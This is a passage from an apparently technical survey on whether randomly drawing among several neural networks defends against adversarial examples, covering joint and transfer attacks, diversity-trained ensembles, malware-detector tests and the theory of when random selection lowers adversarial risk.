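| OPS on ResNet-50 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 99.0 |

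Momentum means that each step also follows the direction of earlier steps, which keeps the attack from fitting too closely to one network. When the attack is computed on ResNet-50 alone, choosing among the four networks with equal probability classifies 38% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50 gets almost none right. When the attacker includes all four networks, the random choice gets only 0.3% right. Changing the selection probabilities would not help, because the joint perturbations fool each network at least 99.4% of the time. MTDeep's payoff table lacked a fourth column for this kind of joint attack.

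The joint attack also worked better on networks it did not include. It succeeded 65% of the time on Swin, compared with 28% for the same attack made on ResNet-50 alone. Of the seven more elaborate ways of combining the networks that Wang and colleagues tested, only two had a higher average success rate than plain averaging, one of them by just 0.3 points.

The networks had no adversarial training, and the budget was four times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so the near-perfect success rates may not hold at the usual budget. Making several networks give the same chosen wrong answer is also harder than making them give any wrong answer. One such targeted attack succeeded on every picture against ResNet-50 but on only 0.9% of pictures against ViT. The best targeted attack crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded on 41.5% against ViT.

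Universal perturbations, the single patterns used in MTDeep's ImageNet test, apply the same idea to pictures. The attacker maximizes an average over pictures instead of an average over networks:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right].$$

These patterns also transfer between networks. Sengupta and colleagues computed each pattern for only one network, but in that test the attacker's best pattern would have fooled a network chosen uniformly at random about 65% of the time. An attacker could also average over pictures and networks at once when computing a pattern.

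Combining whole defenses has the same weakness as combining networks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked feature squeezing, which compares a network's answers on simplified versions of an input, an ensemble of specialist classifiers, and a set of combined detectors. Attacks designed for each combination defeated all three with small changes to the input, and the combinations were not much harder to defeat than their separate parts.

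### A pool of secret networks

*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) proposed picking a network at random from a pool for each query, to stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks. The researchers trained pools of 10, 20 and 50 networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. They argued that transfer depends on the size of the perturbation, and that a small one that moves an input across one network's decision boundary may not move it across another's.

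Their attacker receives one randomly chosen network and knows it completely. The system then draws a network to answer the query, and with ten in the pool, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is the network the attacker has. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy without an attack was about 84%, ten steps of a targeted PGD attack gave these accuracies:

| Budget | The attacked network | One network drawn from ten | Majority vote of ten |
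|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.5 | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| 0.03 | 43.5 | 71.7 | 84.8 |
| 0.08 | 15.8 | 58.1 | 66.5 |

Picking a network at random did much better than using the attacked network, and having the networks vote did better still. Both gains came from the nine networks that the attacker had never seen. Targeted attacks are a lenient test because they tend to transfer poorly. However, the ranking was the same with untargeted attacks.

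The researchers also attacked ten networks jointly. When the same ten then voted, their accuracy fell to almost zero, although the attack needed larger changes to the input than an attack on one network. Ten networks newly drawn from a pool of 100 resisted the weakest version of this attack, but did progressively worse as the researchers made it stronger. The proposal therefore depends on keeping most of the pool secret. The main experiments did not test a white-box attacker, who would know every network in the pool.

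An attacker with similar data can train a similar pool and attack that, without knowing the secret pool's weights. The researchers replied that the defender could then train another pool, and they expected the attacker to stop eventually, once further changes to the input would defeat the purpose of the attack. Attacks have since improved, so secrecy now offers less protection. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS used only ResNet-50 to compute its perturbations, averaging gradients over many randomly altered copies of a picture, and they fooled seven other networks between 90.6% and 98.8% of the time.

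### Training networks to differ

If ordinary training makes networks too similar, the defender can add a term to the training loss that rewards differences between them. Researchers proposed several such methods from 2019 onwards, hoping to gain robustness without the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures that adversarial training usually causes.

Pang and colleagues' adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) concerns the wrong classes. All the networks should give the correct class a high probability, but they should distribute the remaining probability differently. For each network, take the probabilities of the wrong classes, scale them to a vector of length one, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix $V$. Training then minimizes

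$$\sum_i L_i \;-\; a\,H(\bar p)\;-\;b\,\log\det(V^{\top}V),$$

where $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two terms. The determinant is largest when the columns are at right angles, which means that no two networks favour the same wrong classes. This can help a vote, because mistakes spread over different classes may leave the correct class with the most votes. It offers less to a random draw, in which any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

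Gradient alignment loss (GAL), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), targets the cosine directly. It adds the term

$$\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_i,\nabla_x L_j)\big),$$

which grows when any two networks have similar gradients. Transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training also penalizes similar gradients, and it penalizes large ones as well, as Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, explain. The second penalty makes the loss smoother, so that gradients pointing in different directions at the original picture are more likely to stay different nearby. DVERGE works with examples instead. It makes adversarial examples against one network and uses them to train the others, so that each network learns to resist the others' weaknesses.

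According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), ADP's designers tested it against several white-box attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. These tests were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, including ADP and two other designs that used several networks or outputs. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the published figures, and for most, to the level of an undefended baseline under attack.

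Almost all thirteen papers already included some adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were simpler and mostly consisted of gradient steps on a well-chosen loss. They attributed ADP's failure to how the earlier testers had run the attack, a category that covers the choice of algorithm and settings such as the number of steps. They contacted the designers of all the defenses, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

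*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) explained why ensembles trained to differ are hard to attack with standard methods. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of the ensemble's combined output, which sums contributions from all the networks. If training has pushed those contributions in different directions, they partly cancel, leaving a gradient that is small or misleading. Converting scores to probabilities can shrink it further. The ensemble then looks robust because the attack has stalled, a problem Athalye and colleagues had called obfuscated gradients.

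MORA weights each network by how easily an attack on it would change the ensemble's answer, and updates the weights at every step. It reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defenses tested to 0% or close to it, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both budgets are smaller than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

These results are for deterministic ensembles and don't carry over fully to a random draw. Yu and colleagues showed that MORA can fool an ensemble that averages scores while most of its members still answer correctly. If two of five networks are wrong by a wide margin and three are right by a narrow one, the average may be wrong, but a uniform random draw is right 60% of the time. If an attack defeats a majority vote, however, some wrong class has at least as many votes as the correct one, so a uniform draw is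 wrong at least half the time. Finding how far above half the error rate can go requires an attack designed for random selection, such as the ARC attack later used on a randomly drawn DVERGE ensemble.

The theory behind these ensembles also applies only to combined outputs. Deng and Mu proved that, under certain assumptions, averaging two networks gives a lower expected error than one network on pairs of similar examples from different classes. Drawing one network at random does not give this benefit, since it uses only that network's output. Their training method raised the performance of existing ensemble defenses by up to 17%, again with combined outputs.

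### Why low transfer does not rule out a joint perturbation

A single perturbation can fool several networks even when perturbations made against each one fail on all the others. Suppose one network uses only the left half of a picture and another uses only the right half. An attack on either network changes only the half that network uses, so it doesn't affect the other. Transfer is zero, and so is the cosine between the gradients. But an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can make both changes at full strength in the same picture and fool both networks.

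An $\ell_2$ budget makes the attacker divide the change between the networks, so differences do bring some protection. Take $M$ networks with gradients of equal length $\|g\|$, all at right angles. A step along one gradient leaves the other losses unchanged to a first approximation, while a step along their sum raises every loss by about

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}{\sqrt{M}} .$$

If a perturbation of size $r$ is enough to fool any one network, a perturbation that fools all $M$ networks at once needs a size of about $r\sqrt{M}$, or $1.73r$ for three networks. Random selection can therefore help when the attacker's budget lies between $r$ and $1.73r$, but above that the attacker can fool all three.

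For two networks whose gradients have cosine $\rho$, the corresponding factor is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. At $\rho=-0.5$ it is one half, so an attacker needs twice the budget to fool both. It falls to zero only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as in the earlier example of two networks that give wrong answers at 0.6 and −0.6, where no shift can fool both. With more than two networks, the gradients cannot all be opposite to one another.

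Real networks are nonlinear, so low measured transfer is even less reliable as evidence. In the 2026 benchmark, plain gradient steps on ResNet-50 fooled ViT 7.5% of the time, while OPS fooled it 90.6% of the time with the same source network, pictures and budget. Someone who ran only the first attack would have concluded that the two networks have little in common.

To show that no joint perturbation exists, a defender needs a certificate, which is a proof that covers every change within the budget. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) noted that none of the earlier diversity-based defenses had attempted one.

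### Tests of systems that switch networks

Ahmed and colleagues built Ares as a game in which an attacker and a defender take turns. The defender had up to six CIFAR-10 networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG11, each trained with and without adversarial training. In each round, the defender picked one network at random to classify the picture, and the attacker received that network's gradient and took one PGD step. The attacker won as soon as the chosen network misclassified the picture, and lost if that didn't happen within 20 rounds. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and each setup ran 100 times.

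A single standard network lasted a little over two rounds on average, and a random draw among three lasted 4.6. A single adversarially trained network lasted between 8.1 and 8.5 rounds, and a draw among three lasted 9.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixing the two kinds was worse than using only adversarially trained networks. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 lasted 8.4 rounds alone and 5.7 when combined with a standard network, which was usually the first to fail.

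Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the attacker generally wins, that adversarial training delays this only slightly, and that switching among networks is an ineffective defense. The averages leave out games the attacker lost, so readers can't tell from them how often the defense held for all 20 rounds. The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because an attacker who knows every network can compute all their gradients before sending anything, without waiting for the system to draw the networks one by one.

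*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four published systems on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. The systems were MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD (which alters a base network's weights to produce new networks) and *StratDef* (2022), which Rashid and Such had designed. A detector reads a program as a long list of features, such as the system functions it calls, each marked present or absent. The attacker adds features to a malicious program, or removes some where possible, until the detector labels it harmless. Rashid and Such ruled out changes likely to stop the program from working, but they altered only the lists and did not rebuild the programs.

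The attacker did not know that the target switched models. In one attack, the attacker sent the system up to about 1,500 programs and used its answers to train four substitutes: a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The attacker then altered programs to fool the substitutes and kept only those that fooled at least three of the four. This filter selects perturbations that fool several models at once, even though no single optimization includes all the models. The highest evasion rates were 96.3% and 96.1% on the Android collections and 42.3% on the Windows collection, where the attacker could only add features. These rates count only altered programs that had already fooled the substitutes.

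A second attack copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one without using substitutes, checking the system's answer after each change. Averaged across all the defenses tested, including some that did not switch models, it succeeded against 72% and 90% of malicious programs in the two Android collections and 69% in the Windows one. Most defenses failed within 150 queries.

Rashid and Such also looked for fixed sets of changes that worked on many programs, the malware equivalent of universal perturbations. These evaded detection an average of 20% of the time on one Android dataset and less than 5% on the other two datasets. But the researchers only collected sets that had recurred in their earlier attack and didn't optimize any for this purpose, so the low rates don't show how well an optimized set could do.

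MTDeep's failure is weak evidence about random selection, because its optimizer gave all the probability to one model in every test. That is the correct choice when no mixture does better against the listed attacks. DeepMTD's answers hardly varied either. Morphence changed its models only after a set number of queries, and the researchers could estimate that number by sending the same program repeatedly until the answer changed. An attacker who knows the number can finish the attack before the models change.

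StratDef was the only one of the four systems that regularly varied its answers to the same program, and it resisted the substitute-based attack best. On one Android collection, fewer than 1% of the altered programs evaded it. When Rashid and Such resubmitted each successful program 100 times, it evaded the other three systems every time. It evaded StratDef on average 95% of the time on one Android collection, 65% on the other and 53% on the Windows programs. StratDef also combines different kinds of model, so the test can't separate the effect of the random draw from that of the variety of models. StratDef also failed often when the attacker knew which features were most common in harmless programs and could keep querying.

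## When random selection lowers the error under attack

Drawing a network at random protects some inputs from attack but makes others more vulnerable. Two papers from 2023 give the exact condition under which the benefit exceeds the harm for a fixed, finite set of networks. Both assume an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation within the budget.

### The matching penny gap

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always plays heads will lose every round to an opponent who knows this, but one who tosses the coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues noticed the same structure at any input where the attacker can fool $f_1$ with one perturbation and $f_2$ with another, but can't fool both with the same one. The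 attacker then has to guess which network will be selected.

Their matching penny gap measures how much this helps at a given input. Let $V$ be the total probability of the networks that the attacker can fool when allowed a different perturbation for each. Let $J$ be the largest total probability that a single perturbation can fool:

$$V(x,y)=\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\},\qquad J(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}.$$

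The gap is $\pi = V - J$. Suppose the defender picks one of four networks with equal probability, and the attacker can fool three of them using a separate perturbation for each, but at most two using the same perturbation. Then $V$ is 3/4, $J$ is 1/2 and the gap is 1/4.

Averaging both quantities over all inputs shows what the gap is worth. The average of $J$ is the ensemble's adversarial risk, by definition. In the average of $V$, each network contributes its probability $\alpha_i$ times the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool it, which is its own risk $\eta_i$. Subtracting one from the other gives

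$$\eta(\alpha)=\sum_i\alpha_i\eta_i-\mathbb{E}[\pi].$$

The ensemble's risk is therefore the average risk of its members minus the expected gap. It beats the best member exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi]>\sum_i\alpha_i\eta_i-\min_i\eta_i .$$

The right-hand side is the added risk from sometimes using weaker networks. If all the networks are equally robust, the added risk is zero and any gap at all is enough. If the defender draws evenly between two networks whose risks differ by ten points, the added risk is five points.

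A similar condition applies in *strategic classification*, where people adjust their own data to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for a random draw to beat the best fixed classifier. One is that the best fixed classifier still makes errors. Another is that there are two equally good classifiers for which people's best responses never coincide.

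The expected gap can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 for classifiers that each assign a number to class 1 if it lies within some distance $r$ of zero, with a different $r$ for each. A change that moves an outside number into the smallest interval also moves it into all the larger ones, so a single change can fool all the vulnerable classifiers. The gap can reach 1 when there is a single input, at the centre of a disc that represents the attack budget, and each classifier has a straight boundary that touches the disc at a different point, which counts as an error. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers, but never two at once. Each classifier alone has a risk of 1. An even draw among ten of them lowers the risk to 1/10, and a draw spread over all the infinitely many such classifiers lowers it to 0, which gives a gap of 1.

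### From one third to one quarter

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also built a small example with four points in the plane, where the attacker can move a point by a distance of up to 1. Each classifier divides the plane with a straight line. The classifier $f_1$ assigns a point $(u,v)$ to the positive class when $0.825u+0.565v+0.537>0$, and $f_2$ is its mirror image, with the sign of $u$ reversed.

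| Point | Class | Share of the data | What the attacker can do | Risk with an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | 1/2 | Fool neither | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | Fool only $f_2$ | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | Fool only $f_1$ | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | negative | 1/6 | Fool each, but never both at once | 1/2 |

Each classifier alone fails on two of the three points that each hold a sixth of the data, so its risk is 1/3. No other straight line does better. A line that classifies (0, 1) correctly under attack can do the same for only one of the other three points, and a line that fails on (0, 1) has a risk of at least 1/2.

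The even draw fails half the time on three of the points, so its risk is $3\times\tfrac16\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The identity gives the same result. Only (0, −2) has a gap, of 1/2, so the expected gap is 1/12 and the risk is $\tfrac13-\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac14$.

The improvement depends on a narrow margin. From (0, −2), each boundary is about 0.59 away, but in a different direction. To cross both, the attacker has to move the point straight up by 1.05, which is just over the budget. With a budget of 1.06, each line alone would still have a risk of 1/3, and choosing between them at random would have the same risk.

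The example also depends on allowing only straight boundaries. Points of opposite classes are at least 2.7 apart, so a curved boundary could keep all four points safe. The matching penny gap compares a mixture only with its own members. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies the separate problem of comparing a mixture with every possible classifier, for data with more than two classes.

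### Two networks

With two networks, the best probabilities have a simple form, which follows from the five cases that Dbouk and Shanbhag distinguish. Let $s$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool each network but never both at once, $b$ the share on which one perturbation fools both, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the shares on which only $f_1$ or only $f_2$ is vulnerable. The risk is then

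$$\eta(\alpha)=s\,\max(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)+b+a_1\alpha_1+a_2\alpha_2 .$$

Suppose $f_1$ is the more robust network and the defender starts by using it every time. Moving a small probability $t$ to $f_2$ lowers the risk by $st$ on the inputs in $s$, because the attacker's best guess there is now right less often. It also lowers the risk by $a_1t$ and raises it by $a_2t$. Since $a_2-a_1$ equals $\eta_2-\eta_1$, the total change is

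$$t\,(\eta_2-\eta_1-s).$$

If $s$ is larger than the difference between the two risks, the risk under attack falls linearly as probability moves to $f_2$, until the draw is even. Beyond that point, the attacker switches to targeting $f_2$ on the inputs in $s$, and the risk rises again. If $s$ is smaller than the difference, moving any probability to $f_2$ raises the risk.

This is the two-network theorem of Dbouk and Shanbhag. Randomizing beats both networks if and only if $s>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. The best draw is then exactly 50/50, and its risk is

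$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-s).$$

If random selection does not lower the error under attack, the defender should always use the better network. The table shows an example with two made-up networks, whose risks are 0.50 and 0.54.

| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Risk from $f_1$ alone | Risk from $f_2$ alone | Risk from an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool each, but never both at once | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
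| Fool both at once | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fool only $f_1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Fool only $f_2$ | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Fool neither | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The share in the top row, 0.10, exceeds the difference of 0.04, so an even draw lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.47. Suppose instead that on most of those inputs a single perturbation fools both networks, so that the top share is 0.03 and the next is 0.42. The networks' own risks stay at 0.50 and 0.54, but an even draw now has a risk of 0.505, so the defender does better with $f_1$ alone.

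A slightly stronger network should never get, say, 55% of the draws, because the attacker chooses separately for each input. On every input in $s$, the attacker targets whichever network is more likely to be drawn, so the target switches at 50/50 for all of these inputs at once. MTDeep's game produced uneven probabilities because it balanced averages over a whole test set. Dbouk and Shanbhag used the theorem to question boosted adversarial training, a 2020 defense whose designers had reported 0.9 and 0.1 as the single best pair of probabilities.

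### Three or more networks

For larger sets, it helps to record each perturbation as a string of zeros and ones, with a one for each network that it fools. With $M$ networks there are at most $2^M$ such strings. If $\mathcal{U}(x,y)$ is the set of strings that the attacker can produce at an input, then

$$\eta(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u\in\,\mathcal{U}(x,y)}u^{\top}\alpha\Big].$$

Each $u^{\top}\alpha$ is linear in the probabilities, so the risk is convex and piecewise linear, and any local minimum is global. The formula holds for any kind of network and any closed, bounded set of perturbations, so it doesn't require the attack budget to be measured with a norm.

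The minimum always occurs at a corner where flat pieces meet. For three networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the defender needs to compare only ten draws:

- one network every time (three options)
- an even draw between two networks (three options)
- one network half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time (three options)
- an even draw among all three.

All ten are needed. Suppose that on half of the inputs, one perturbation fools both $f_2$ and $f_3$, while $f_1$ needs a different one. On the other half, $f_1$ is safe, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ need separate perturbations. Alone, $f_1$ has a risk of 0.5 and the other two have a risk of 1. Using $f_1$ half the time and the others a quarter each gives a risk of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=0.375$. Choosing each with equal probability gives 0.5, the same as $f_1$ alone. Adding two networks that the attacker can always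 fool can therefore reduce the risk below that of the third network alone.

If the defender knows only the networks' individual risks, sorted so that $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, the most that anyone can say about the ensemble is

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\;\le\;\eta(\alpha)\;\le\;\eta_M .$$

The upper bound follows from the identity, since the gap is never negative and an average can't exceed its largest term. Deterministic ensembles have no such guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag constructed an example with two linear classifiers and two points. Each classifier is right about a different point by a score of 1 and wrong about the other by a score of 3. Summing the scores gives the wrong answer on both points even without an attack, while picking a classifier at random gives the right answer half the time. They add that this doesn't make deterministic ensembles more vulnerable in general.

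The lower bound describes the best case for the defender, in which no perturbation fools two networks, and wherever the attacker can fool one network, it can also fool every less robust one. If the defender draws evenly among the $k$ most robust networks, the attacker can fool at least one of them on a share $\eta_k$ of the inputs, and succeeds on each of those inputs with probability $1/k$. The risk is $\eta_k/k$, and the defender picks the $k$ that minimizes it.

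Under this bound, going from $m$ networks to $m+1$ improves the best case only if $\eta_{m+1}\le(1+1/m)\,\eta_m$. A network with a risk of 0.2 can therefore never gain from a single partner whose risk is above 0.4. If every other member has a risk of 1, the bound becomes $\min(\eta_1,1/M)$, and a network with a risk of 0.25 would need at least four such partners to gain anything.

### How close real ensembles come

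Dbouk and Shanbhag measured ensembles of networks that they had adversarially trained from different random starting weights. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The averages and the last two columns are calculated from their results.

| Ensemble | Average member | Best member | Even draw | Limit set by ordinary mistakes | Limit set by the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
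| Five ResNet-20s | 42.1 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 73.9 | 88.4 |
| Five MobileNetV1s | 46.4 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 78.9 | 89.2 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 48.6 | 48.8 | 51.4 | 81.0 | 87.1 |

Random selection lowered the error under attack in every case, by 2.6 to 3.5 points compared with the best member. Because the members were almost equally robust, including the weaker ones added almost no error, and nearly the whole gap became a gain. For the ResNet-20s, random selection helped almost as much as switching to a single MobileNetV1, which needs nearly four times as much arithmetic per picture.

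Even so, the results fall far short of the bound. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the networks misclassify some unaltered pictures, which an attacker can leave alone. This limits the ResNet-20s to 73.9%. Shared weaknesses account for the remaining 28 points. On average, the attacker could fool 2.90 of the five networks per picture by attacking each separately, and 2.71 with a single perturbation. The expected gap is the difference divided by five, or 3.7 points.

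Networks trained from different random starts tend to be fooled by the same adversarial examples, including in deployed software. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considered releasing a retrained model in place of the one in use, so that attackers would never have the real target. Adversarial examples made on a single model trained with a different seed still fooled the target, though less often than those made on the target itself. When the attacker trained several models and attacked them together, the success rate approached that of a direct attack, and smaller changes were enough.

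Weak attacks make the gap look larger than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested the same five ResNet-20s with several attacks. The even draw's accuracy was 57.5% under a one-step attack, 49.3% under PGD on the networks' average loss, and 45.8% under their strongest attack, which was built for mixtures. Compared with the members' average of 42.1%, these figures imply gaps of 15.4, 7.2 and 3.7 points. Such errors usually favour the defense because measuring $V$ requires fooling only one network at a time, while measuring $J$ requires finding the best perturbation against all of them together. If that search falls short, the measured $J$ is too low and the gap too high.

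### Computing the best probabilities

With more than three networks, the number of candidate draws quickly becomes too large to check one by one. Dbouk and Shanbhag instead use an iterative method, which they call the optimal sampling probability algorithm. It starts from an even draw and repeats four steps:

1. Attack every training picture, looking for the perturbation that fools the largest total probability under the current draw.
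2. For each network $i$, compute $g_i$, the share of pictures on which these perturbations fooled it.
3. Calculate the current risk, $\sum_i\alpha_ig_i$, and keep the probabilities if it is the lowest so far.
4. Move probability away from the networks that were fooled most often:

$$\alpha^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\Delta\Big(\alpha^{(t)}-\frac{a}{t}\,g^{(t)}\Big).$$

Here $a$ sets the size of the first step, with later steps smaller, and $\Pi_\Delta$ replaces the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities. For example, suppose three networks start at one third each, the attack fools them on 50%, 55% and 60% of the pictures, and $a$ is 1. The new probabilities are about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28. The attack then runs again on the ensemble with these probabilities, and may concentrate on the network that has become more likely to be selected.

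Because the risk is convex, the method converges to the best probabilities for the training pictures. The guarantee improves only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it means little for the ten rounds at a time that Dbouk and Shanbhag ran during training. Their results are better evidence that the method is useful. They applied it to five MobileNetV1 networks from MRBoost, a training method designed for deterministic ensembles. Each network was less robust than the one before, with accuracy under attack falling from 46.2% to 33.4%. The algorithm gave the last network a probability of zero and the other four a quarter each, which raised the ensemble's accuracy from 48.1% to 48.9%. The fifth network would have been included under the rule of thumb from the lower bound, which is based only on the best case.

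For the independently trained ensembles in the table above, optimized selection probabilities gave the same score as equal ones. Optimizing the probabilities matters mainly when some networks are much weaker than others.

The convergence proof assumes that step 1 always finds the worst perturbation, which no practical attack can guarantee. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) proved that constructing an optimal attack on a set of classifiers is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This holds even for linear classifiers with two classes, once the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data. They also noted that attacking the average of the classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

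Even with two classifiers, the measured risk can be too low. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, examined ARC, the attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed for mixtures and used in these measurements. With two straight boundaries in a plane, ARC can miss a perturbation that fools both classifiers if the region containing such perturbations is very small. An evaluator would then count the input as one on which the attacker has to guess which classifier will be drawn. In the example with risks of 0.50 and 0.54, missing the joint perturbation on 7% of inputs would lower the reported risk of an even draw from its true value of 0.505 to 0.47.

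## Whether a mixture can beat every fixed classifier

The matching penny gap determines whether a mixture beats the networks it draws from. But a defender could also build a different, fixed classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Published theorems seem to conflict on whether a fixed classifier can always do as well as a mixture. Their assumptions differ about which classifiers the defender may build, how many classes there are, and whether attacking carries a penalty.

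### A game with a penalty for attacking

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued for randomizing. They describe two-class classification as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier, which can be the sign of any continuous function, and the attacker picks a rule for moving each input by at most the budget. The attacker's gain is the error rate.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of non-random choices, a classifier and an attack, where neither player would gain by switching alone. One can exist in this game. Suppose the two classes follow identical bell curves centred at equal distances on either side of zero, and the classifier's boundary is at zero. The attacker shifts every input towards the boundary by the full budget, which is too small to carry the centres past zero. The curves move closer together, but zero is still the best boundary, so neither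 player has a reason to change.

Pinot and colleagues considered this attacker unrealistic because it alters inputs even when this achieves nothing. They therefore reduced the attacker's gain by $\lambda$ times the share of inputs it changed, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. They obtained similar results when they instead penalized the average distance the attacker moved the inputs.

With the penalty, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. The best attack on a given classifier changes only inputs that it can push across the boundary. It moves every positive input out of the strip on the positive side that lies within the attack budget of the boundary, and it leaves the negative inputs in the strip alone because the classifier already gets them wrong. Only negative inputs remain in the strip, so the defender would do better to label it negative. But this moves the boundary, which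 gives the attacker a reason to change the attack. The proof assumes that both classes can occur anywhere in the input space.

A best fixed classifier can exist even if the defender would want to change it after seeing the attack, because the definition of adversarial risk has the defender move first.

The paper's second theorem compares any fixed classifier $h_1$ with a mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, a copy of $h_1$ that relabels the strip. The mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than $h_1$ if the defender uses $h_1$ with a probability $\alpha$ that is below 1 but above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

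The proof is easiest to follow when the inputs lie on a line. Suppose $h_1$ labels inputs above 0 positive, $h_2$ labels inputs above 1 positive, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. Let $\lambda$ be 0.2 and $\alpha$ be 0.9. The table shows the chance of a wrong answer for the inputs on which the two classifiers can differ under attack, and for the positive inputs in the strip.

| Inputs | $h_1$ alone | Mixture, with the penalty | Mixture, without the penalty |
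|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Negative, from −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Negative, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The attacker could push a positive input from the second row into the strip, where $h_2$ misclassifies it, but this would succeed only 10% of the time, which doesn't justify the penalty of 0.2. A negative input in the strip is already misclassified 90% of the time. Pushing it past 1 would raise that to 100%, but the gain of 0.1 is again less than the penalty. The mixture therefore beats $h_1$ by 0.1 times the share of the data that is negative and lies between −1 and 1.

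Without the penalty, the attacker does both, and the better of the two classifiers does at least as well as the mixture, because classifiers with nested regions like these have no matching penny gap. The advantage in this proof therefore comes entirely from deterring the attacker, which also accounted for part of the benefit in Biggio and colleagues' spam filter.

The guaranteed advantage shrinks with the penalty. Since $\alpha$ must exceed $1-\lambda$, with a penalty of 0.01 the defender must use $h_1$ more than 99% of the time, and the improvement is less than one percentage point. With no penalty, the theorem doesn't apply.

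Pinot and colleagues did not let the attacker randomize. As in MTDeep's game, this restriction doesn't weaken an attacker who knows the defender's mixture. It matters only when the attacker has to commit before knowing the mixture.

### Letting both players randomize

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues removed the penalty and let both players randomize in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021). In their opening example, half of the data is negative and lies at 0. The other half is positive and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move an input by up to 1. Classifier $f_1$ labels inputs below −1/2 as positive, and classifier $f_2$ labels inputs above 1/2 as positive.

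Each classifier alone has a risk of 1, because the attacker can move the positive inputs to 0 and move the input at 0 to whichever side the classifier labels positive. If the defender instead picks one of the two classifiers at random with equal probability, moving the input at 0 succeeds only half the time, so the risk is 3/4.

If the attacker always moves the input at 0 to 1, a defender who knows this can reduce the risk to 1/2 by always using $f_1$. If the attacker instead moves it to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the risk is 3/4 whichever classifier the defender uses. Neither player can now gain by switching strategies, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

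Meunier and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium, or an approximation as close as desired, exists under mild conditions on the loss. The lowest risk the defender can guarantee by choosing a mixture first equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by choosing a random attack first. An exact equilibrium always exists if the defender has a finite set of classifiers, but with an infinite family the defender may only be able to approach one.

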